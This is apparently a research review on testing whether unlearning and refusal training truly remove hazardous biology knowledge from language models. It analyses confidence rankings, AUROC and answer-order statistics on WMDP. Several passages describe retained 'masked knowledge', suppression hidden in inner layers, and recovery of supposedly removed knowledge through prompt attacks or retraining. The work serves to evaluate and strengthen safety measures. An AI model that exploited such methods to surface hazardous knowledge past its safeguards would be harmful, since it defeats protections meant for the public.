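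If sorting by confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on a large balanced test, the model's scores must depend on the answer key in some way. That dependence could come from clues in the wording of the options rather than from remembered biology. Scores can also depend on the key without confidence being useful, as Gemma 3 1B's results on MMLU showed.

The proof applies only to confidence measures calculated from the four option scores. It doesn't cover a classifier that reads the model's activations.

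### Signal detection theory and mixed difficulty

Psychologists reach a similar conclusion through signal detection theory, a model of decisions based on noisy evidence. Suppose someone has to say whether a dim light was present. Their internal signal tends to be stronger when the light is there, but it varies from trial to trial, so the signals with and without the light form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The person answers yes if the signal is above a threshold, and is more confident the further the signal is from that threshold.

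When d′ is zero, the two curves coincide, so a signal of any strength is equally likely with or without the light. Even a person who feels very sure will then be right only half the time. Fleming and Lau (2014) conclude in *How to measure metacognition* that such a person couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, because "the correct trials are flukes".

Fleming and Lau assume that every trial is about equally difficult. This is reasonable when an experimenter controls the brightness of a light, but a knowledge test mixes questions that a model can answer with questions that it can't. The model that scores 28% has very high sensitivity on 51 questions and zero sensitivity on the other 1,222. Its strong signals on those 51 make its confidence useful, even though its average accuracy is close to chance.

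A chance-level average can also hide differences between people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave volunteers a logic puzzle in which they had to choose which two of four cards would test a rule. As a group, the volunteers did not score significantly above chance. But those who took longer were more accurate, mostly when the rule described a realistic situation. Response time therefore helped identify the more accurate volunteers, rather than the more accurate answers of a single volunteer.

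A mixture of known and guessed answers always has an expected score slightly above chance. If true accuracy is exactly 25% and confidence still helps identify correct answers, some answers must be worse than guesses. When the answers are grouped by confidence, any group above 25% accuracy requires another below it, because the overall average is 25%.

Difficulty also affects how to interpret a fall in AUROC after unlearning. Fleming and Lau point out that AUROC usually falls when people do worse at the task itself, even if they are no worse at judging their own answers. In the known-or-guessed model, AUROC is 0.5 + k/(2a) if every known answer ranks above every guess. For Zephyr-7B's biology results, this would give 0.91 before unlearning and 0.63 after. Confidence would separate known answers from guesses perfectly in both cases, but AUROC would fall because a much larger share of the right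 answers would be guesses after unlearning.

Psychologists often correct for task performance by converting the quality of confidence into the same units as d′, which gives a value called meta-d′, and dividing that by d′. Fleming and Lau warn that the ratio can become extreme when d′ is small, as it is near chance. Cacioli rejects the ratio for open-ended questions because they have no two-way decision from which to calculate d′, and cites work that reaches the same conclusion for tests with several options.

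Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once we know the model's confidence. He sorts answers into eight confidence groups and calculates:

(information that confidence gives about correctness) / (total uncertainty about correctness)

The result is 0 if confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 for his four ordinary models on trivia questions. With eight equal groups, the 28% model would get only about 0.02 even if its 51 known answers ranked first, because the top group would also contain about 108 less certain answers. As with AUROC, a low value doesn't rule out a small group of very accurate answers.

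### Blind insight

There is some evidence that people can have useful confidence without being any good at the task. Scott, Dienes and colleagues reanalysed eight experiments with 450 student volunteers and named this effect in *Blind Insight* (2014). The volunteers memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They then judged whether each of 60 or 64 new strings followed the rules, which half of them did, and rated their confidence from 50 (a pure guess) to 100 (complete certainty). The researchers treated any rating above 50 as confident.

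To find people who couldn't do the task, Scott and colleagues selected those whose d′ was zero or lower over the first 75% of trials. They then analysed only the last 25%, so that they selected and tested people on separate trials. This left 33 people, each with 15 or 16 judgements. Their average d′ on these trials was −0.06, not significantly different from zero. But their confidence still distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, with a d′ of 0.23 (p = 0.028), about the same as for people who could do the task.

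This result is less useful than it sounds. Confident answers were right 50% of the time, so keeping only those would have been no better than chance. The useful information was in the guesses, which were right only 42% of the time. Someone who reversed them would have been right 58% of the time.

neurobanter's *I just dropped in (to see what condition my condition was in)* (2014), a blog post by the research team, argues that different confidence thresholds on a single signal can't explain the result. The team thinks that confidence must draw on extra information, or must use the original signal in a substantially different way. It leaves open which of these is correct. In the paper, Scott and colleagues suggest that people may have detected some of their errors without being aware of it, and lowered their confidence as a result.

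They also tested several less interesting explanations:

- **Button errors.** People who pressed the wrong button and noticed might have reported no confidence. But for this to push guesses down to 42%, confident answers would have had to be at least 58% right.
- **Unequal variation.** The internal signal might vary more for strings that follow the rules. The researchers simulated 1,000 experiments with zero sensitivity and a large difference in variation. Only 1% of them produced a relationship between confidence and accuracy as strong as the real one.
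- **A shifting threshold.** People might have had some ability but applied an inconsistent standard, which would lower their measured d′. In simulations with a true d′ of 0.46 and a widely varying threshold, only 0.2% had a measured d′ as low as zero.

These simulations assumed that every string of a given type was equally difficult. If some were easy and others misleading, and people tended to guess on the misleading ones, confidence could be related to accuracy even when average d′ was zero. A model that knows 10% of the answers and scores below chance on the rest would have the same kind of mixture.

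The way people were selected is another problem. Scott and colleagues first used half of the trials to choose people at chance, but those 53 people scored significantly above chance on the other half, so the researchers used 75% of the trials for selection instead. This was reasonable, since a longer selection period gives a better estimate of ability. But they made the change after seeing the first split fail, and a p-value of 0.028 is high enough that such choices could matter. The calculation also required every combination of answer type and confidence to occur in the last few trials, which left only 198 of the 450 volunteers across both groups.

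The first split failed for a reason Shanks gives in a general critique of this kind of selection. Any test score combines ability with luck, so people selected for low scores will include some who were unlucky. When the selected group takes another test, its average tends to rise towards that of the whole group, which is called regression to the mean. Shanks recommends selecting people on one set of trials, such as the odd ones, and checking that they are still at chance on an independent set, such as the even ones. Scott and colleagues did check the later trials, but with 33 people they could not measure d′ precisely. Their 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.18, so a small amount of ability remains possible.

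The same thing can happen when developers choose between unlearned models. Suppose they try 20 settings, each leaving a model with a true accuracy of 28% on the biology questions, and the models' guesses are independent. The lowest of the 20 scores would be about 25.8% on average. If the developers report only that model, it will appear to know much less than it does. They can avoid the problem by using half the questions to choose the model and reporting its score on the other half.

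If blind insight is real, the most natural explanation is that decisions and confidence rely on partly different evidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* models this with one internal signal for the action and another for confidence. The more strongly the two signals correlate, the less the confidence signal can reveal about errors in the action, so the model allows blind insight when the correlation is weak. Suppose a person answers two-option questions by tossing a coin, but has a separate sense of the correct answer that is right 60% of the time. The person is confident when this sense agrees with the coin. Overall accuracy is 50%, but confident answers are right 60% of the time and the others 40%.

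*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* also predicts that people should judge their accuracy better after making a decision than before, because their own action gives them extra evidence. This fits an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who showed people a word and asked whether it solved an anagram they had studied. People's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when they had already answered. This supports the idea that confidence and decisions draw on partly separate evidence, but it doesn't show that confidence can be useful when decisions are at chance.

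A language model's letter scores determine both its answer and any confidence measure calculated from them, so the measure adds no separate evidence. If those scores are independent of a balanced answer key, they can't produce blind insight. Other kinds of confidence could, because a model that writes an answer and then rates it processes the answer as new input, and a classifier trained on activations may use information that didn't affect the choice of letter. Even if letter probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones, stated confidence or such a classifier still might.

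## Refusal training: whether the order of the answers survives

Refusal training can lower a model's test score to chance, or to zero, while the model still ranks the correct option first on most questions. It can also disturb that ranking. To tell which happened, a tester has to know how refusals are graded and how training changed the model's scores for the four answer options.

### How refusals enter the score

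Suppose a model would get 64% of a test right if it answered every question, but it refuses 61% of them, whether or not it knows the answer. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.39 × 64%, or about 25%. That score looks like guessing, although 64% of the answers the model gives are right.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found an extreme case when they tested six chat models on MMLU, scoring each by its most probable first letter and again by the answer it wrote. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every "moral scenarios" question, so it failed that subject completely on written answers but did much better on letter probabilities.

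Forced choice removes refusals from the score, but it can still underestimate a model. Chat models often begin with a word such as "Sure", and the letter with the highest probability at that point may not be the one they go on to choose. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by letter probabilities and 41.0% by written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a wider gap for Gemma-7b-Inst, which scored 30.2% by letter probabilities and 50.8% by written answers. Letter probabilities alone would suggest that this model knew very little. The gap was under two points for the largest Llama 2 model, but a near-chance forced-choice score is more convincing when the written answers also score near chance.

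Testers can also add "I don't know" as a fifth option (E). Gu, Du and colleagues tried this on the WMDP biology questions in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026). Models unlearned by gradient ascent and its variants chose E very often, but they chose it about as often when "I don't know" was replaced with an irrelevant remark about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the five options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" on 19.2% of questions, and the weather remark on 17.7% when that replaced it. Both rates are close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model's earlier choices reflected a preference for the last position, so they weren't evidence that it could detect its own lack of knowledge.

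### Why the order can survive a refusal

A model converts the scores of all possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives token i the probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z is a token's score and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the four letters have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −1, and training raises the score of a token that begins a refusal to 8. If we ignore all other tokens, the probabilities are:

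| | A | B | C | D | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 8 |
| Probability | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.7% |
| Share among the four letters | 76% | 10% | 10% | 4% | – |

The model now refuses over 99% of the time, yet A has the same 76% share of the letters' total probability as before. The ratio of any two letters' probabilities is exp(z(i) − z(j)), which doesn't depend on the refusal score. Raising that score therefore changes neither the order of the options nor any confidence measure calculated from their shares.

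This holds only if the tester divides each letter's probability by the total for the four letters. Lowering the refusal score from 8 to 5 would raise A's raw probability from 0.25% to 4.7% but leave its share of that total at 76%. Sorting answers by raw probability would therefore partly sort the questions by how strongly the model refuses them.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a false statement, replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from a true statement, and checked whether the output moved towards "TRUE". The resulting maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The direction that separates true from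 false statements in the models' activations also changed little, but the direction associated with refusal differed between base and further-trained models. Refusal may therefore be largely an addition that leaves existing knowledge in place. However, these models had gone through general post-training, not refusal training alone, and the experiments did not measure how they ranked answer options.

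### When training changes the options too

The softmax example no longer applies if training changes the letters' scores relative to one another. If A's score also fell from 2 to −1, the model would still refuse over 99% of the time, but A's share among the letters would drop from 76% to 13%, tying it for last place.

The choice of examples in refusal training can encourage a model to make correct answers less likely. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous questions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer was one of 80 refusals, and the rejected answer was the full text of the correct option. A model can satisfy this objective by making refusals more likely, correct answers less likely, or both.

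The researchers scored the model by its most probable letter, so refusing couldn't lower its score. Its accuracy on WMDP biology still fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, slightly below the 29.9% they measured after RMU. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.1% to 49.7%, so some of the loss may reflect general damage to the model. The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy without teaching the model any new biology, so the knowledge wasn't gone.

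Gu and colleagues report the opposite pattern on the same questions. When they tested a method that trains a model to answer "I don't know", the model refused often but kept high multiple-choice accuracy, which they call "masked knowledge". On WMDP, the correct option has therefore stayed ranked first after refusal training in some models but not in others. One likely reason is that the DPO training used the correct answers as examples of what to avoid.

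Developers can also deliberately train a model to give every answer option the same probability. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions they generated about ten real people. They used no example refusals but adjusted the training until the model began to refuse. It then refused 92.7% of open questions about these people. Its accuracy on five-option questions fell from 74.3% to 18.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Its entropy over the options was 1.61 in natural-log units, which is the maximum for five options to two decimal places.

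Near-maximal entropy alone wouldn't prove that the model had lost its ranking of the answers. Probabilities of 21%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 19% also give an entropy of 1.61, and if the correct option always had the 21%, accuracy would be 100%. The low accuracy rules this out. The results were less clear when the researchers required a yes or no. The model answered yes to 77.6% of true statements about the people and to 58.1% and 65.5% of two sets of false ones. A model with no information should answer yes equally often to true and false statements. But there were only 23 true statements, so the difference could be due to chance, and a person's name can give clues to facts such as nationality.

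*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines refusal with removal. The method decides when to refuse using a quantity called free energy, which in its simplest form is −log Σ exp(z) over all tokens, where z is each token's score. Adding the same number to every score changes the free energy without changing any probability, so the method could in principle trigger refusals without changing the order of the answer options. In practice the order changed too. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 64.6% to 25.7%, about what guessing would give.

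### Ranks after refusal: a study with invented people

The most detailed evidence on option order comes from models that process both images and text. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 500 fictitious people, each with a face and a biography. They taught the profiles to the model Qwen3-VL-8B, then tried to make it forget 5% of them. Their main tests of option order used 120 four-option questions about the people it was meant to forget.

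They aimed for what they call honest ignorance, meaning that a model's responses match what it still knows. They set three conditions for it. First, in a forced choice, the model should neither reliably rank the correct option first nor push it last, and its ranking should give no usable signal when the options are reordered. Second, it should refuse questions about forgotten people while answering others. Third, its performance on everything else should stay about the same.

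Under the first condition, a reversed order is a failure, though accuracy alone would make it look like excellent forgetting. The condition also comes close to requiring that a model's scores be independent of a balanced answer key. If they are, sorting by confidence can't help reveal what the model knows.

Their own method trains the model in three ways at once:

- **Refusal.** A frozen copy of the original model, told that it doesn't know the person, provides the probabilities that the model in training learns to match. The researchers remove the forgotten answer from these probabilities so that the copy can't teach it again.
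- **Knowledge suppression.** Training lowers the probability of the words that contain the answer, such as the person's name, without penalising the rest of the sentence.
- **Retention.** On questions about other people, the frozen copy receives the correct answer and again provides the probabilities to match.

For comparison, the researchers also made the original model refuse without changing its weights. In one version, they instructed it to reply only "I don't know". In another, called steering, they added a fixed vector to its last-layer activations to push it towards refusal. The table shows the results, along with those for a model trained without the part that suppresses knowledge. Refusals count as wrong in the first column of results, and the margins are differences in log-probability.

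| Model | Accuracy with refusal allowed | Exact "I don't know" replies | Forced-choice accuracy | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67% | 0% | 64.17% | +1.30 |
| Instruction to refuse | 0% | 100% | 43.33% | −0.24 |
| Steering | 0% | 92.50% | 45.83% | +0.16 |
| Trained without knowledge suppression | 42.50% | – | 50.00% | – |
| Full method | 5.00% | 70.00% | 15.83% | −3.69 |

The instruction and steering both reduced ordinary accuracy to zero, but forced-choice accuracy stayed at least 4.6 standard errors above chance, so the order of the options partly survived. It survived less completely than in the softmax example, where forced-choice accuracy would have stayed at 64.17%.

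These two results also show how much knowledge forced-choice accuracy can miss. The instruction lowered accuracy by 21 points, but it can't have removed any knowledge because it didn't change the model's weights. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, these accuracies would imply that it knew about 24% of the answers with the instruction and 52% without it.

This problem doesn't show up in one of the study's summary measures, which counts a refusal as honest if the model also gets that question wrong in a forced choice. The full method scored 58.33% on this measure, and the original model with the instruction scored 56.67%, even though the original model still had all its knowledge.

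Chen and colleagues attribute the full method's low score to the knowledge-suppressing part. Forced-choice accuracy was 50.00% without that part, which supports their view. But removing the refusal part instead gave 58.33%, only six points below the original model. Most of the damage to the order of the answers appeared only when the researchers used both parts.

### Does the new order still give the answer away?

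The full method moved the correct option out of first place without concentrating it in last place. The table shows where the correct option ranked in the forced choice, and includes results for 2,364 questions about people the model was supposed to remember.

| Model and questions | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, people to forget | 64.17% | 25.83% | 9.17% | 0.83% |
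| Full method, forgotten people | 15.83% | 30.00% | 30.00% | 24.17% |
| Full method, other people | 63.32% | 23.56% | 10.45% | 2.67% |

For the forgotten people, the correct answer fell at each of the four ranks about equally often, but the order is not obviously random. The model ranked the correct answer first on 19 of the 120 questions, about 2.3 standard errors below the 30 expected from guessing. A test of all four ranks together gave weaker evidence against a random order (p = 0.091) because the counts for the other three ranks were closer to 30.

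Chen and colleagues then checked whether anyone could exploit the unevenness. Among rules that always choose the same rank, the best are to pick the model's second option or its third, and either would be right 30.0% of the time. If the order were random, a rule chosen in advance would do this well about one time in eight. The researchers corrected for picking the best of the four rules after seeing the results and got a p-value of 0.473, so the 30.0% gives no real evidence of a usable pattern. Someone who rejected the model's first choice and guessed among the other three would be right about 28% of the time.

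They also showed each question in four orders, so every option appeared once under each letter. Average accuracy was 27.71%, compared with 56.04% for the original model. The low score of 15.83% thus seems to depend largely on the positions of the options, rather than on a stable tendency to avoid the correct answer.

The 27.71% is 133 right answers out of 480, 13 more than guessing would give on average. Whether luck could explain the surplus depends on how the model's answers to the four orders are related. A model that always chose the letter A would get exactly 120 right, so any surplus would be evidence of knowledge. A model that chose an option at random and kept to it in every order would get all four versions of a question right or all four wrong, and its total would typically vary by about 19.

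A stronger reason for doubt comes from the benchmark's separate test set, which has reworded questions and altered images of the same forgotten people. Accuracy there was 40.00% with the full method and 60.83% for the original model, and neither model was forced to choose an answer. Accuracy was only 3.89% when the original 120 questions were reworded, so the altered images may have brought the answers back. The near-even ranks therefore describe the model's behavior on one set of questions and images, and they don't establish that it had forgotten the people.

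The ranks also don't show whether confidence could identify the right answers. Chen and colleagues compared the options within each question but did not sort the questions by confidence, so their rank table would be the same whether the AUROC was 0.5 or 1.

The model still had strong preferences among the four options, even though the ranks were evenly spread. A margin of −3.69 means that the best wrong option is about 40 times as probable as the correct one. The model's confidence could therefore vary from question to question, and the existing scores would be enough to calculate the AUROC. With 19 right answers and 101 wrong ones, the standard error would be about 0.07, so 120 questions would be enough to detect a strong separation but not a weak one, such as the AUROC of 0.57 for the model that knows 4% of the answers.

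Invented biographies are also a limited guide to hazardous knowledge. The model learned them in one late round of training, and each question tests a separate fact about one person. A model learns biology or cybersecurity from many texts during its original training, and related facts can help it rule out wrong options even when it can't recall the answer. Suppressing a name may therefore be easier than removing every reason to prefer the correct option on a WMDP question.

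## Unlearning: whether the order of the answers survives, flattens or reverses

Unlearning can lower a model's accuracy to chance by removing most facts and leaving a few intact (uneven forgetting), by making the scores of the four options uninformative (flattening), or by pushing the correct option below the wrong ones (reversal). Each outcome leaves a different pattern in the AUROC, the most confident answers and the rank of the correct option. The table shows these patterns for hypothetical models that guess on all questions not mentioned.

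| Outcome | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of the top 10% | Correct option at rank 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven forgetting: 4% of facts survive, with the highest confidence | 28% | 0.57 | 55% | 28 / 24 / 24 / 24% |
| Flattening on every question | 25% | 0.50 | 25% | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% |
| Reversal on 40% of questions, with the highest confidence | 15% | 0.26 | 0% | 15 / 15 / 15 / 55% |
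| Reversal on 40% of questions, with the lowest confidence | 15% | 0.74 | 25% | 15 / 15 / 15 / 55% |

Reversal has two rows because the model's confidence can be low or high once the correct option scores below the others. Suppose the correct option has a score of 4 and the other three have 0. If unlearning lowers the 4 to −4, the three wrong options tie at about 33% each, so the model has little confidence in its pick. But if one of the wrong options had a score of 3, the same change would leave the model 91% confident in that option.

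A tester who reported only the AUROC for a reversal with low confidence would wrongly conclude that the model had a reliable subset of answers. An AUROC of 0.74 is similar to what ordinary models achieve on trivia, but this model's most confident answers are only 25% accurate. The AUROC is high because the least confident answers are all wrong, while the most confident ones are guesses.

Surviving and reversed answers can also cancel out in the average. If a fraction k of the facts survive, the correct option ranks last on a fraction r, and the model guesses among four options on the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k − r)/4. This equals 25% when r = 3k, so each surviving answer can offset three reversed ones. With 5% surviving and 15% reversed, accuracy is the same as guessing, but the correct option ranks last on 35% of questions.

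### Gradient ascent, NPO and CALIBURN

Gradient ascent lowers log p, where p is the probability of a token in the text to be forgotten. The slope of log p with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p, so each training step pushes the score down in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.10 when p is 0.9 and 0.75 when p is 0.25, so gradient ascent initially acts much more strongly on weakly held facts than on strongly held ones. If training stops early, the facts that remain should mostly be ones in which the model was confident. If training continues, the push keeps growing after the correct answer has fallen level with the alternatives, which makes reversal more likely.

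NPO compares p with its value in the original model, p₀. Writing r for p/p₀, its loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the developers choose. This loss can't fall below zero, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, which has no limit. NPO multiplies the push by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as p falls. NPO should therefore reverse fewer answers, because most of the pressure can disappear before the correct option has dropped far below the others.

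Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBURN* that comparison with a fixed original model gives weak penalties where the original probability was high, which is where unlearning is most needed. Their method replaces p₀ with 1 − p, calculated from the current model, and treats each token separately. It multiplies the push by β·p^β/(p^β + (1 − p)^β), so tokens that the model still predicts confidently get the most weight.

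The next table applies the three formulas to a one-token answer that starts with a probability of 0.9. Each entry is the push on the answer's score.

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO (β = 1) | CALIBURN (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

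At the start of training, gradient ascent and NPO both push down an answer with a probability of 0.25 more than seven times as hard as one with a probability of 0.9. CALIBURN pushes down the more confident answer slightly harder, so it should remove knowledge at the top of the confidence ranking earlier than the other two methods. Any knowledge left would more likely be in answers with middling or low confidence, so accuracy could stay above 25% even if the most confident answers were not highly accurate.

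These predictions depend on the settings. With β = 0.1, NPO's push at a probability of 0.25 would be 0.70, nearly the same as for gradient ascent. The calculation also assumes that training can adjust each answer separately. In practice, developers unlearn WMDP topics by training on research papers and code, so any effect on the scores of the letters A to D is indirect. Many of the most predictable tokens in a paper are ordinary words, and CALIBURN gives those extra weight too.

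Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested the methods on Zephyr-7B, unlearning biology and cybersecurity separately. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target subject and on MMLU after unlearning.

| Method | Biology | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.70 | 58.10 | 44.00 | 58.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.65 | 25.25 | 33.77 | 48.79 |
| NPO | 62.69 | 56.88 | 36.89 | 55.34 |
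| CALIBURN | 28.36 | 51.37 | 28.69 | 53.01 |
| RMU | 31.89 | 57.18 | 26.93 | 57.81 |
| RMU without a retain set | 25.84 | 25.50 | 24.61 | 25.50 |

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to chance on both biology and MMLU, which looks like general damage that flattened the scores on everything. None of the methods in the comparison pushed accuracy clearly below 25% on either hazardous subject, so the averages give no sign of widespread reversal, although correct answers that survived on some questions could hide reversals on others.

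NPO barely changed the biology score. This may be because it computes its loss over a whole passage, which makes r the product of the ratios for all the tokens. If the probability of each of 500 tokens falls by just 1%, r drops to 0.0066. With β = 1, the push to unlearn is then only about 1% of its original strength, even though no single fact has become much less likely. Yang, Zhong and colleagues also attribute NPO's weak results to a loss that doesn't treat tokens separately.

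Zhang and colleagues reported 32.7% on biology for the same model after NPO with a KL penalty, while Yang, Zhong and colleagues reported 63.16%. For gradient ascent with the penalty, the figures were 34.9% and 62.77%. Knowing which unlearning method was used is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model has forgotten, and an even poorer guide to what has happened to its ranking of the answers.

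CALIBURN's biology score of 28.36% is 2.8 standard errors above chance. If each answer came from either retained knowledge or a random guess, about 57 of the 1,273 would come from retained knowledge. The argument from the loss implies that the model would give few of those 57 with very high confidence, but the published scores are averages and can't confirm this.

Limiting how much unlearning damages a model can also leave most of the hazardous knowledge in place. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) stopped training when a model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted from the original model's by a small fixed amount. By then, their own method had substantially lowered the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to correct answers on 95 held-out WMDP biology questions, but the existing methods had hardly lowered it.

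The three researchers attribute this to existing methods having mainly altered directions in the model's activations that ordinary text also uses. These directions represent common words and broad biological vocabulary more than particular facts. Changing them would affect most questions in a subject alike, which makes flattening more likely than uneven forgetting. But the probability of the correct answer can't show whether its rank changed, since the wrong answers may have become less likely too.

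### Evidence of reversal inside a model

The clearest sign of reversal comes from Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?* They unlearned facts about celebrities, such as which country a person is from, from two models with three billion parameters. One of their methods, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the facts to be forgotten with ordinary training on those to be kept. They stopped training when accuracy on three-option questions reached 33%, the chance level.

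They then multiplied each neuron's activation by the slope of the correct answer's probability to estimate how much the neuron raised or lowered that probability. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the neurons that supported the correct answer should have lost influence. But for most methods, the larger change was an increase in influence against the correct answer. The researchers concluded that the model still had the knowledge but had learned to suppress it.

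To check the order of the answers, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities and compared the correct answer with one randomly chosen wrong answer. In a model with no information, the correct answer would rank higher half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, it ranked higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, so someone with access to those layers would do better by choosing the lower-ranked answer. With the researchers' own method, which penalises growth in influence against the correct answer, the figure was about 50%.

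The way the researchers selected questions could explain part of this. For some tests, they kept only the facts that the unlearned model had got wrong, which also seems to explain the 0% accuracy they report for forgotten facts. If a model ranks three options at random and we keep only its errors, the correct option is second or third equally often, so it ranks above a randomly chosen wrong option just 25% of the time. If the layer comparison used only such errors, selection alone could produce a figure close to 20%, at least near the output. The 50% result for the researchers' own method counts against this explanation if they selected its questions the same way.

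The reversal, if real, is in the model's inner layers, and later processing can change the order before the model answers. At the output, Chen and colleagues found the correct option spread across all four ranks, not concentrated in last place, after unlearning information about invented people.

### Why RMU should flatten the scores

RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one fixed vector, c·u. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what this would do to the model's output if it succeeded completely. They assume that every token of hazardous text has the activation c·u + ε at the chosen layer, where ε is a small random error. If g stands for the later layers and W for the final conversion into token scores, then

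scores ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J describes how strongly the later layers respond to small changes in their input. The scores therefore follow a normal distribution around W·g(c·u), which is the same for every question.

Only the error varies between questions. If it is pure noise, the scores are independent of the answer key, and sorting the answers by confidence can't help. The model may still strongly prefer one letter on every question, because the fixed part of the formula can favour it. Flattening here means that the scores carry no information about the correct option, even if they are far from equal.

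Dang and colleagues also expected RMU to make the model less confident. They gave the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B all 3,260 WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, had each write 30 tokens per question, and recorded the highest score at every token. These top scores were generally lower and varied less in the unlearned version.

This supports the prediction about confidence but doesn't show that the ranking was lost. The top score can fall without changing any probability if all the scores fall by the same amount. Even if RMU did reduce confidence, the order could survive. Halving every score, for example, would change neither the order of the options nor the ranking of questions by the gap between their top two scores. The experiment also combined the tokens of right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

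The theory is most convincing where RMU moves the activations closest to the target. Dang and colleagues found that activations for the forget texts pointed almost exactly in the chosen direction when c was 5 or 10, but less so when it was 1 or 2. They also developed a version that sets the target size for each text from the size of its original activations. Its accuracy was 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, both consistent with guessing, while standard RMU scored 28.8% on each.

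These alignment measurements come from the forget texts, which are research papers and code. A short exam question may differ enough from those texts to keep some of its original activation. RMU could then flatten the order of the answers for questions that most resemble the forget texts and leave it partly intact for others. Which facts survive would then depend more on a question's wording than on the original model's confidence. The 31.2% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B on biology is consistent with this, although clues in the answer options could also explain it.

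### Letter scores and written answers

A model might score the correct letter highest but write something else. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, checked for this with eight unlearning methods on WMDP biology. They compared the accuracy of the highest-scoring letter with the accuracy of the token the model produced, giving 25% credit, as for a guess, when that token wasn't one of the four letters. The two measures were highly correlated, and they concluded that refusals and formatting errors were not hiding the models' knowledge.

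This comparison uses only the model's top choice. Both accuracy figures would be the same whether the answers the model still knew had the highest confidence or were scattered through the ranking. So getting the same accuracy from letter scores doesn't mean the scores contain no further information.

The comparison also hints at uneven forgetting. Averaged over several rewordings of the questions, a model unlearned with RMU answered with a letter only about 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were correct. Responses without a letter received 25% credit, which brought the overall score to about 30%. Giving a letter may therefore be a crude sign that the model's answer was reliable. A model unlearned with another method, Erasure of Language Memory, gave a letter 90% of the time, and around 30% of those answers were correct. Its overall score was about the same, but it had no similarly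 accurate subset.

An accuracy of 40% is well above chance for a group of that size, but most of the answers were still wrong. Jang and colleagues did not sort the answers within the group by confidence, so the group could contain a much more accurate subset.

### Are the surviving facts the confident ones?

Sorting by confidence is most useful if the model is most confident in the facts that survive unlearning. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, provide some evidence against this. They studied general knowledge in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large public graph of facts about people, places and organisations. For each model, they chose 200 facts that it knew and tried to remove them with five unlearning methods.

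A model that has lost a fact may still know others that imply it. Wei and colleagues therefore asked the model about related facts, up to three links away in the graph, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They adjusted the probabilities to match the model's actual accuracy, measured confidence by entropy, and counted a related fact as known if the model chose "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1 bit. A second language model then rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target fact from those that remained.

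Their measure of success is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning. In most cases, it was at least 20% lower when they included related facts than when they tested the target facts alone. The difference was smaller, about 15%, for NPO applied to the Llama model through a small set of added weights, which scored 0.69 on the target facts alone and 0.585 with related facts included.

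Wei and colleagues then varied the entropy limit for the Llama model. Unlearning looked more successful under a stricter limit, which counted only facts the model held with higher confidence. So some of the information that helped recover the targets was in facts held with lower confidence. A tester who checks only a model's most confident answers could therefore underestimate how much hazardous knowledge it retains.

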